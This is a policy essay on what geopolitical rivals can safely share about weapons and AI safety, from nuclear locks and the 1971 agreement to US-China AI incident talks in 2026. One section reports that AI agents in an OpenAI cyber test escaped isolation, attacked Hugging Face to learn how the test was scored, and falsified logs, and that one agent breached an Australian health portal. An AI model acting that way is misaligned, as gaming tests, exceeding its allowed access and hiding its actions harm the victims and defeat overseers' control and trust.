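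*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

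*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when states share nuclear safety technology with others, including rivals. Ding argues that wanting to help is not enough once the technology becomes complex. A weapons laboratory that hears about a coded lock can probably build its own. But if the lock is built deep into the warhead, explaining it may reveal part of the warhead's design. Experts can share that kind of technology only if they have worked with their counterparts long enough to trust them and to know what they can safely say.

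Even a simple warhead lock could make a rival more dangerous in one way. A government that does not trust its own officers may store its warheads far from its missiles. With locks, it might be willing to send them to field units, ready to fire at short notice. Each warhead would be harder to misuse, but leaders would have less time to reconsider in a crisis.

### Why China and Pakistan did not get the locks

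The Clinton administration decided against sharing permissive action links with China in the early 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered sharing them with Pakistan and also decided against it. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, quotes a New York Times report on the debate within the government. Many of the government's nuclear experts favoured sharing the links because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. Others worried about what Pakistan would learn. The Pakistanis also had doubts, because an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that let the United States turn off their weapons.

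The law probably mattered less than this account suggests. The treaty forbids helping states other than its five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons. China, unlike Pakistan, is one of those five, yet the United States still refused it. American secrecy law would have applied to both countries, but the fear of giving away weapon designs seems to have been reason enough to refuse.

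The United States gave Pakistan other help instead. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes a secret programme that reportedly cost $100 million and supplied intrusion detectors, identification systems, fencing, helicopters and night-vision goggles. This equipment protects a weapon from the outside, so neither government had to discuss how the weapon worked. But a fence does little to stop an officer who is already inside it, and a coded lock matters most in that situation.

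Lewis mentions that in 1999, after Pakistan's military coup, a friend of his proposed that the United States declassify basic information about the locks. Pakistani engineers could then have built their own, without American parts that might hide a kill switch. This would have resembled what the United States did with the Soviet Union, and it might have reduced both governments' fears, although anyone else could have read the information too.

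The refusals fit Ding's explanation but do not prove it. There are few cases to compare, and the countries differed in their politics and their relations with Washington as well as in their contacts between scientists. American and Chinese scientists did have some contact. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the two countries worked together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. He describes China as a latecomer in all these fields and eager to learn. Such an exchange would have been easy to start, but it would also have given American officials reason to worry about which side was gaining more.

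Such contacts are now weaker. The two governments opened a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation. NTI helped host an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026. If Ding is right, such meetings may matter more than their modest agendas suggest, because a government that later wants to share something complicated will need people on both sides who already know each other.

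### What the 1971 agreement left secret

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety without teaching each other anything about weapons. During their talks on limiting strategic arms, they noticed that both were worried about accidental war and set up two working groups, one on improving the hotline and one on what each side should tell the other after a nuclear incident. Both groups produced agreements, which the governments signed on 30 September 1971.

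In the U.S. Department of State's text of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each side promises to maintain its own guards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to improve them "as it deems necessary". Each side must immediately tell the other about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and must try to make the weapon harmless. It must also report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. It must give advance notice of a planned missile launch if the missile will leave its territory in the other side's direction. The two sides send urgent messages over the hotline.

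The agreement sets no standard for the guards and provides no means of inspecting them. This kept it from helping either side build a better weapon, but also from helping a side whose guards were poor. It contributed to safety mainly by requiring governments to report events, though each government decided for itself which events were serious enough.

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 shows how much that discretion mattered. It was close to the kind of event the agreement describes, yet the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. Moscow could have argued that Petrov had dismissed the warning before it created any risk of war. A report would also have revealed a weakness in the new Soviet satellites to Moscow's main enemy.

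### Why a test is harder to share than a lock

Testing an AI system usually helps meet both of the nuclear designers' demands at once. Engineers who find out why a drone mistakes school buses for army trucks can correct the fault, and the drone will then attack fewer buses and more trucks. A coded lock doesn't make a weapon more effective in this way, because it only controls whether the weapon can fire. The closest AI equivalents to the lock are tests of whether a drone stops on command, stays out of a forbidden area, or holds its fire after losing contact with its operator.

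Horowitz and Scharre admit that their testing proposals have this problem, and that it arises only if the proposals succeed. As a partial remedy, CNAS suggests that a state could describe how its testing bureaucracy works without revealing the technical details. Research shared between civilian scientists would need similar limits, because most knowledge about AI has more than one use. Horowitz and Scharre say that governments would have to weigh the danger of a rival's unsafe systems against the danger of its effective ones, but they do not say how.

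One unpleasant argument for leaving an enemy's weapons untested is that the enemy's haste can help the other side. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which were mature until after the war. CNAS uses this example to show that war makes militaries hurry, but a general who expects a war may prefer that the enemy keep wasting money this way.

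The argument for withholding safety knowledge is much weaker in peacetime. A rival's unreliable drone on patrol may hit an airliner or a neutral ship, or sink one belonging to the state that withheld the knowledge. A government that wants its rival to skip tests is also likely to end up with less reliable weapons itself, because of the race to the bottom on safety.

### Low-risk research on AI safety

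Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, asked which kinds of technical AI safety work rivals could share at low risk. They considered civilian and government research and identified four ways cooperation might go wrong.

Sharing safety knowledge might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it better behaved but also more useful. Cooperation might also help a rival more than it helps the state that is ahead. It might reveal secrets about other things. Researchers estimating how much damage an AI hacker could do, for example, need to know where a country's networks are weak. Finally, a partner might abuse its access by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

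The group judged each risk for four areas of research.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Gives a rival an advantage | Reveals other secrets | Gives a rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Methods of evaluating models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
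| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software tools | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest area because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how a developer should protect a model from theft. Countries have already written common encryption standards while keeping their own secure systems private. The main risk is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own products.

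Research on verification is fairly safe because it can be limited to checking claims that both sides already know about. Confirming that a particular set of data trained a model reveals less than finding out from scratch which data did. The Open Skies Treaty used the same principle by allowing only certified cameras with a fixed resolution. But a partner that helped design the checking equipment could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws, which might also have eased Pakistan's fear of a kill switch. They rate the risk of developing the methods as low, but using them inside a rival's data centre or drone would still raise the secrecy problem that has prevented so many limits on weapons.

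Sharing evaluation methods is riskier because good testers try to get the best possible performance from a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since written that instruction into some products. A test for a dangerous ability can also give a target to someone trying to build that ability. An army that received a rival's test of how well drones find camouflaged tanks could use the scores to train its own drones.

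The risk depends on what the two sides share. Rivals could probably share testing tools more safely than the tests themselves. The British government's AI Safety Institute, for example, has published Inspect, a software framework for running tests, which can be used without revealing the most sensitive questions. Early trials suggest that a model can also be tested in a sealed computing environment that keeps the test data private.

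These ratings are expert judgments, and nobody has measured the risks. The ratings also concern AI safety in general, so a defence ministry might rate the same work as more dangerous when it involves weapons. The researchers did not compare benefits, which leaves a serious gap in the case for protocols. A document that only records common knowledge may be safe to share partly because it changes little.

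RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of permissive action links. It suggests that the United States may want, for its own sake, to make Chinese AI safer, but that risk management protocols and incident reporting are safer choices than technical cooperation. Its agreement with Bucknall and colleagues lends the conclusion some support, but two of Bucknall's co-authors work at RAND, so the analyses may not be fully independent.

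### From the fact of testing to the code

A military that wants to be open about testing can share four things, listed here from the least to the most risky.

| What it shares | What it could do for safety | What the rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that it tests | Reduces the pressure on the rival to skip its own tests, if the rival believes it | Almost nothing |
| Its procedures, such as who must approve a system and at what stage | Makes the claim more believable and gives the rival a model to copy | A better-run testing programme |
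| Its methods for finding faults | Helps a rival that wants to test well but does not know how | More reliable weapons, perhaps fielded sooner |
| Its test results or code | Warns of particular faults and makes an accident easier to explain | Weak points to attack, or software to copy |

Sharing procedures and sharing methods address different problems. A military may field unsafe weapons because it is in a hurry or because it does not know how to test them. A military in a hurry may slow down once it believes its rival is not about to overtake it, even if it learns no new techniques. Descriptions of another country's approval process will help only a little if the military does not know how to test its weapons. This distinction matters for the exchange of testing practices that the United States and China planned in 2026, since "practices" could mean either procedures or methods.

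Test results belong at the bottom of the table because they can show an enemy how to fool the system. After an accident, however, withholding information may be more dangerous than sharing it, which is why the 1971 agreement required reports of certain incidents but no disclosure of safeguards. A state could apply the same rule to AI by keeping ordinary test results secret but disclosing a fault that has caused a shooting.

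### When teaching a rival to test pays off

A state gives a rival little it could use in a war by disclosing that it tests its systems or by outlining a procedure. Sharing code or detailed results usually gives away too much. The benefits and risks are closest to balanced when a state shares its methods, so whether that is worthwhile depends on the rival and the method.

Suppose a state's rival plans to field patrol drones in two years, and the state is considering whether to teach the rival a better way to test them. The state looks ten years ahead. In each year of service, there is a 2 percent chance of an accident that would do the state 100 points of damage. There is also a 1 percent chance each year of a war, in which the drones would do 100 points of damage. Better testing would halve the chance of an accident but raise the damage in a war to 150 points.

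| | No help | Help, drones fielded on schedule | Help, drones fielded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in service | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected loss from accidents | 8 × 0.02 × 100 = 16 | 8 × 0.01 × 100 = 8 | 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10 |
| Expected loss from war | 8 × 0.01 × 100 = 8 | 8 × 0.01 × 150 = 12 | 10 × 0.01 × 150 = 15 |
| **Total expected loss** | **24** | **20** | **25** |

Helping leaves the state better off if the rival keeps to its schedule. If the help persuades the rival to field the drones two years sooner, the state ends up slightly worse off than if it had shared nothing. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the rival's reason for waiting matters. A cautious military may be holding its drones back because it does not trust them, and better tests would remove that reason. A reckless one would field them anyway, so until a war came, better tests would only make the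 drones safer. The case for sharing methods is therefore stronger with a reckless rival, although such a rival may also be less willing to use what it learns.

Whether the help makes both sides safer also depends on the chance of war. Even with the drones on schedule, the extra war damage outweighs the accidents prevented once the yearly chance of war rises above 2 percent. Two states that mainly fear a collision on patrol should therefore be willing to share more than two that are preparing to fight over an island.

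Sharing a procedure offers a smaller gain at less risk. If better approval rules cut accidents by only a tenth and left the drones' performance in war unchanged, the total loss would fall from 24 to 22.4. Such rules are also less likely to bring the drones into service early, because each added approval takes time.

Some methods are safer to share than others. Testing whether a drone obeys an order to stop does more to improve control over the drone than to improve its ability to find and hit targets. Testing how well it recognises targets improves both, so a state that expects to be a target should be slow to share that test. Sharing tests of stopping still carries some risk, because an army that can rely on its drones to stop may be more willing to deploy them, just as a government may be more willing to deploy nuclear warheads that have coded locks.

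A state can suspend a hotline or withdraw from a code of conduct if relations get worse, but it cannot take back what it has taught a rival about testing. Before sharing such knowledge, it should therefore consider the chance of war over all the years the knowledge will be useful, even if relations are currently good. Yet the working relationships that Ding considers necessary for sharing safety knowledge about complex technology take years to build, so experts would need to start meeting before their governments had decided what, if anything, the experts could share.

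## What governments have agreed on military AI since 2023

Experts have not settled what rivals can safely share, but since 2023 governments have signed declarations on military AI and voted on it at the United Nations, and the United States and China have opened talks. The table lists the main results. None is a treaty, and none obliges a state to give up a weapon. The only two promises about use are between the United States and China, and only one side has given a detailed account of the second.

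| Date | Text | Parties | Legal force | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, summit in The Hague | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Political | Nothing |
| February 2023, revised November 2023 | US-led Political Declaration | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Political | Nothing; lists good practices |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, summit in Seoul | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Political | No weapons; asks for human control over nuclear use |
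| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement | United States, China | Political | Use: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | UN resolution on AI in the military domain | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | Recommendation | Nothing |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Recommendation | Nothing; urges states to finish a draft |
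| February 2026 | Principles, summit in A Coruña | 35 states, without the United States or China | Political | Nothing |
| 25 September 2026 | Dialogue and channel for AI incidents | United States, China | Political | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Review conference on conventional weapons | Parties to the convention | Procedural | Nothing yet; two more years of talks |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump-Xi understanding | United States, China | Spoken | Use: a human takes part in major military decisions |

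### The American declaration

The US State Department launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The revised text lists ten measures for states to implement domestically. For instance, armed forces should review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their service life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each state decides how to implement the measures, without outside verification.

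The February text also asked states to keep humans in control of every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The November text left out this request, which was the only part of the February text that resembled a limit on use.

By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, many of them American allies and partners. Officials from endorsing states first met in March 2024 and formed groups to work on testing, accountability and oversight. Regular contact could build the trust that Ding thinks experts need before they share anything complicated. But an American officer is unlikely to mistake an ally's malfunctioning drone for the start of a war, and the states whose drones he might misread that way did not endorse the declaration.

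The declaration has no withdrawal procedure, so a government that loses interest can stop acting on it. Its standing under the Trump administration is easiest to judge from that administration's response to similar texts. The administration did not sign the principles from the 2026 summit, and it voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons after the Biden administration had supported two earlier ones. American forces may still follow many of the ten measures, because several came from the Pentagon's own policies. That would keep some of the safety benefit, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government that cannot see the tests.

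### Summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the responsible use of military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including China and the United States, backed a short and very general call to action.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a longer blueprint, which restored the sentence about nuclear weapons that the United States had dropped from its own declaration. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint, including the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse it.

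The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed its twenty principles, but the United States and China did not.

More demanding texts may explain the loss of China's support in 2024, but they don't explain the loss of American support in 2026 well. The A Coruña principles asked for human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing, training, and some exchange of information where national security allowed it. Washington had accepted much the same in 2023 and 2024. The diplomats at Puscas's workshop had also rated shared practice in testing among the most acceptable measures on her list. The change of government in Washington probably mattered more than the wording, since voluntary measures are easy to discard.

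### Votes in the General Assembly

UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, but every member state can vote on them, so the votes show which measures each state is willing to support. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in 2025, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. Both are communication measures, since they ask states to talk and do not impose any restrictions.

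A separate series of resolutions deals with autonomous weapons. The Assembly passed the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions; the second in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions; and the third in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the second resolution, voted against the third. Russia opposed all three.

In late 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. More than a hundred states supported it, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it. Either may have done so without wanting software to launch missiles, since a government can accept a principle and still refuse to let states without nuclear weapons write the rules for its command system. But the votes show that a large majority in the Assembly is weak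 evidence of what nuclear-armed states will accept.

### Two more years in Geneva

Governments are working on a possible limit on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Experts have discussed these weapons there since 2014. In 2023 the parties told them to draft the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026, but did not decide whether it would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

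The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. This slows progress, but a protocol agreed in Geneva would have the consent of the convention's main military powers from the start, which the landmine ban never had. At the review conference of November 2026, the parties extended the work by two years and again left open whether the result would be binding.

Twelve years of discussion about limits on weapons have produced a draft and a new deadline. Communication and safety measures have gained more signatures, but many of these are on texts that call for practices states say they already follow.

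### A promise about nuclear weapons

The clearest limit agreed since 2023 is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to both governments' accounts.

The Lima statement limits use. Either country may still build software that could launch a missile, as long as a person makes the decision. The statement doesn't provide for inspections, data exchange or a complaints procedure. It covers only the decision itself, while the Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier, also covered the actions that inform a decision, including the work of warning software.

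Xi may have been able to accept the promise because its wording is narrow. It covers one decision, which both leaders would want to make themselves anyway, so they give up almost nothing, and no one has to explain how warning data travels through the system.

### Agents that broke out of a test

In 2026, Washington and Beijing turned from nuclear weapons to AI incidents in general. That year, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, broke into other people's computers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how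 the test was scored. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the agents also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

Neither case involved an army, but governments still have reason to worry, according to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

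The dates of the July attack show how hard that would be. According to OpenAI, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese electricity company and Beijing had called on 14 July, the White House could have denied ordering the attack, but it would also have denied an attack it had ordered. A week later it could have passed on OpenAI's findings. Beijing would then have asked for the logs, which the agents had tried to falsify.

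The talks began before the break-ins made the problem urgent. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described discussions with China about guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He did not think the two countries would be talking if China were ahead. Similarly, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP in November that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks. If both are right, American interest in talking could fade as China catches up. China has been willing to talk while behind, although some Chinese scholars say openness is too risky for the weaker side.

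### One agreement in two wordings

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House gave its account of what he and Trump agreed in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what the fact sheet and China's State Council said about AI.

| | United States | China |
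|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Stage reached | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

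The two texts are so similar that officials must have worked from a common draft. Neither restricts any model, weapon or chip, and neither defines "incident".

The two statements differ most obviously in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". According to the fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints almost in full, both leaders agreed to use his term. China's own statement still used "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

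For now the choice of term is mostly a matter of taste, because the American government uses "SI" for AI of every kind. It could matter later if officials have to decide what the channel covers. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An ordinary recognition program that sent a drone to the wrong target would not count under that definition, but it plainly would under the Chinese wording. A sentence in the eventual rules stating that the two terms mean the same thing would remove the doubt.

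The leaders also described the purpose differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of always keeping AI under human control. A channel for incidents suits both positions because it leaves open whether anyone should regulate the technology. China also has a wider aim, in which Washington has shown little interest. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for governing AI worldwide and wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

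### A channel that belongs to the trade talks

The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the two countries' economic talks, would run it under the existing mechanism for trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* adds that they had already held a first session during their meetings of 20 to 23 September. Both official texts use the word "next", which fits the ministry's account, though some press reports called the November round the first.

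The incident channel is therefore not a military hotline. At the same summit, the two governments promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports this as a separate item. The defence ministries also have their own telephone link. If an American naval drone fired on a Chinese ship because of a software fault, it would be both a military incident and an AI incident, and nothing published in September specifies which line officials should use. They would do well to settle this beforehand, since the people who understand the software and the people who command the ships may be on different lines.

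Placing an AI channel within the trade talks has some advantages. Economic officials from both countries met throughout 2026, and their talks don't involve the disputes over Taiwan and close-in patrols that have led Beijing to suspend military contacts. But the two countries also have economic disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same week. The trade truce runs only until January 2027. Beijing has used the suspension of military contacts as leverage, and it could do the same with an AI channel during an economic dispute.

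### Who answers, and about what

In September, nobody outside the U.S. and Chinese governments could tell which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Shortly before the November summit, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking AFP whether the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement, by contrast, named the events that each side had to report.

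Earlier rounds of talks and remarks by Bessent hint at the likely threshold. According to *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Infostart, the earlier rounds dealt with notice of incidents that reach the level of national security. Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

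The experts VOA interviewed had different triggers in mind. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely one would be an agent that gets into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice of trigger affects how useful the channel would be. Triolo's would have covered the break-in at the Australian portal if the portal had been Chinese, and it might produce many messages. Under Chan's, both governments might stay silent about an intrusion that had not yet done damage, and such intrusions are easy to mistake for preparation for an attack.

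Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Two governments could discuss an attack by a criminal group, but if one of them is the attacker, it has a strong incentive to report the attack as an accident. Sisson also thought that anything affecting nuclear command should reach both countries' leaders quickly, which would require connecting the AI channel to the presidents' own line.

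Triolo pointed out that each government would first need rules obliging AI companies to report serious incidents to it before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that technical staff at the existing AI safety institutions, or at new regulatory bodies, could handle the messages. OpenAI needed a week to connect its agents with the attack in July, so an official who waited for a confirmed report would have had nothing to send for most of that time. The channel would probably work better if it also carried early and uncertain messages, such as a report that a company had lost track of some agents. Governments will be reluctant to send these. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, and a company may fear that its admission will reach a foreign competitor.

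### What happened in November

Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations that the Treasury released the same day. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's text, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the passages on AI. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping them subject to human judgment. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

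A plan to exchange testing practices goes further than the September texts, which mention only exchanging views on risks and benefits. The plan covers models that have not yet been released, most of them commercial. An army that adapted such a model would gain some of the safety benefits, but the plan does not mention testing military systems.

The channel still seems to have been a plan when the leaders met, because AFP wrote that they would try to bring the idea "closer to fruition". The Shenzhen summit ended eight weeks after the September agreement. Washington and Moscow took about ten weeks to get their hotline working in 1963, so the delay is not yet a sign of failure.

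Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's account of the meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry had promised a second session of the dialogue before the end of the month. Reports from the summit do not make clear whether He and Bessent held one separately from the presidents' talk.

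Trump told reporters that he and Xi thought it was good to have safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", but when asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, in Czech). The two also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and the three reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying there had also been a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons.

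### Human involvement in "major" operations

A day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports him saying that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

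If China shares this understanding, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, because it covers conventional forces too. But there is little evidence that China does. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements released after the talks included it. By contrast, both governments had put the Lima promise in writing. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by China's state news agency that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it does not mention military decisions.

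Bessent's versions also differ from each other. If a human must take part in every military decision that AI makes, a warship's defences could not fire automatically at an incoming missile, and both navies would surely refuse to give up that ability. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, it permits nearly everything. The rule would be met if a general ordered an offensive and thousands of drones then chose their own targets for the next week.

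Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He said that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. Any definition could be tested against a case in which an uncrewed patrol vessel in a disputed strait mistakes a flare for a shot and fires back. The narrower rule, which covers only the launch of a major operation, would permit this even if a major operation followed.

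## Whether communication measures lead to limits or take their place

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit could lead to a real limit on autonomous weapons, or the two governments could go no further. People who want to start with communication expect that officers and diplomats who exchange notices and visits will get used to dealing with each other, and that their governments will come to trust each other enough to bargain over weapons. Critics think that talks and declarations let governments appear to act while they keep arming. Horowitz and Scharre raise a milder form of this worry when they warn that a vague code could weaken political will.

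Europe offers the best test of whether communication measures lead to limits or take their place. Between 1975 and 1990, largely the same group of countries agreed first to announce their military exercises and then to give up large numbers of weapons.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

In August 1975 the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania signed the Helsinki Final Act, the result of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). They promised to give each other 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. This promise "rests upon a voluntary basis", according to the official text (CSCE, *Helsinki Final Act*, reprinted 2016). Countries hosting exercises could invite foreign observers, but decided how many could come and on what conditions.

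The Final Act also provided for follow-up meetings to consider new proposals. At the Madrid meeting of 1980 to 1983, the members agreed to negotiate measures that would be militarily significant, be verifiable and apply to all of Europe. They settled these terms in September 1983, the same month the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, so good relations cannot explain the agreement.

Negotiations in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986 produced much stricter rules, which the U.S. Department of State's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) summarises.

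| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Host may invite them | Host must invite them above 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspections | None | On the ground or from the air, with no right of refusal |
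| Very large exercises | No restriction | Over 40,000 troops only with a year's notice; over 75,000 only with two years' |

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) allowed a state that suspected an unannounced exercise to demand an inspection. The host had to let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours and could not delay them by disputing their reasons. Up to four inspectors could then spend 48 hours in the area. The host could keep them out of defence installations, ships and military vehicles, and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. These restrictions reduced the conflict between openness and secrecy, because inspectors only needed to see whether a large force was in the field.

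One gap in the rules was that a government did not have to warn other countries of an exercise in advance if it had not warned its own troops. The rules also did not require any state to reduce its army, although a general who wanted to use an exercise of 80,000 troops as cover for a surprise attack would have had to announce the exercise two years ahead.

### The treaties of 1987 and 1990

Limits on weapons followed quickly. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters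 between the Atlantic and the Urals.

This order of events does not show that the earlier measures led to the treaties. The two sides began talks on reducing their forces in Central Europe in 1973, before they had agreed to give each other any notice of exercises. NATO had made the talks a condition for holding the Helsinki conference. These dates conflict with Kühn's (2018) claim in *Structuring Security*, a report for a Vienna research centre, that the voluntary measures of 1975 gave the two sides enough trust to move on to those talks.

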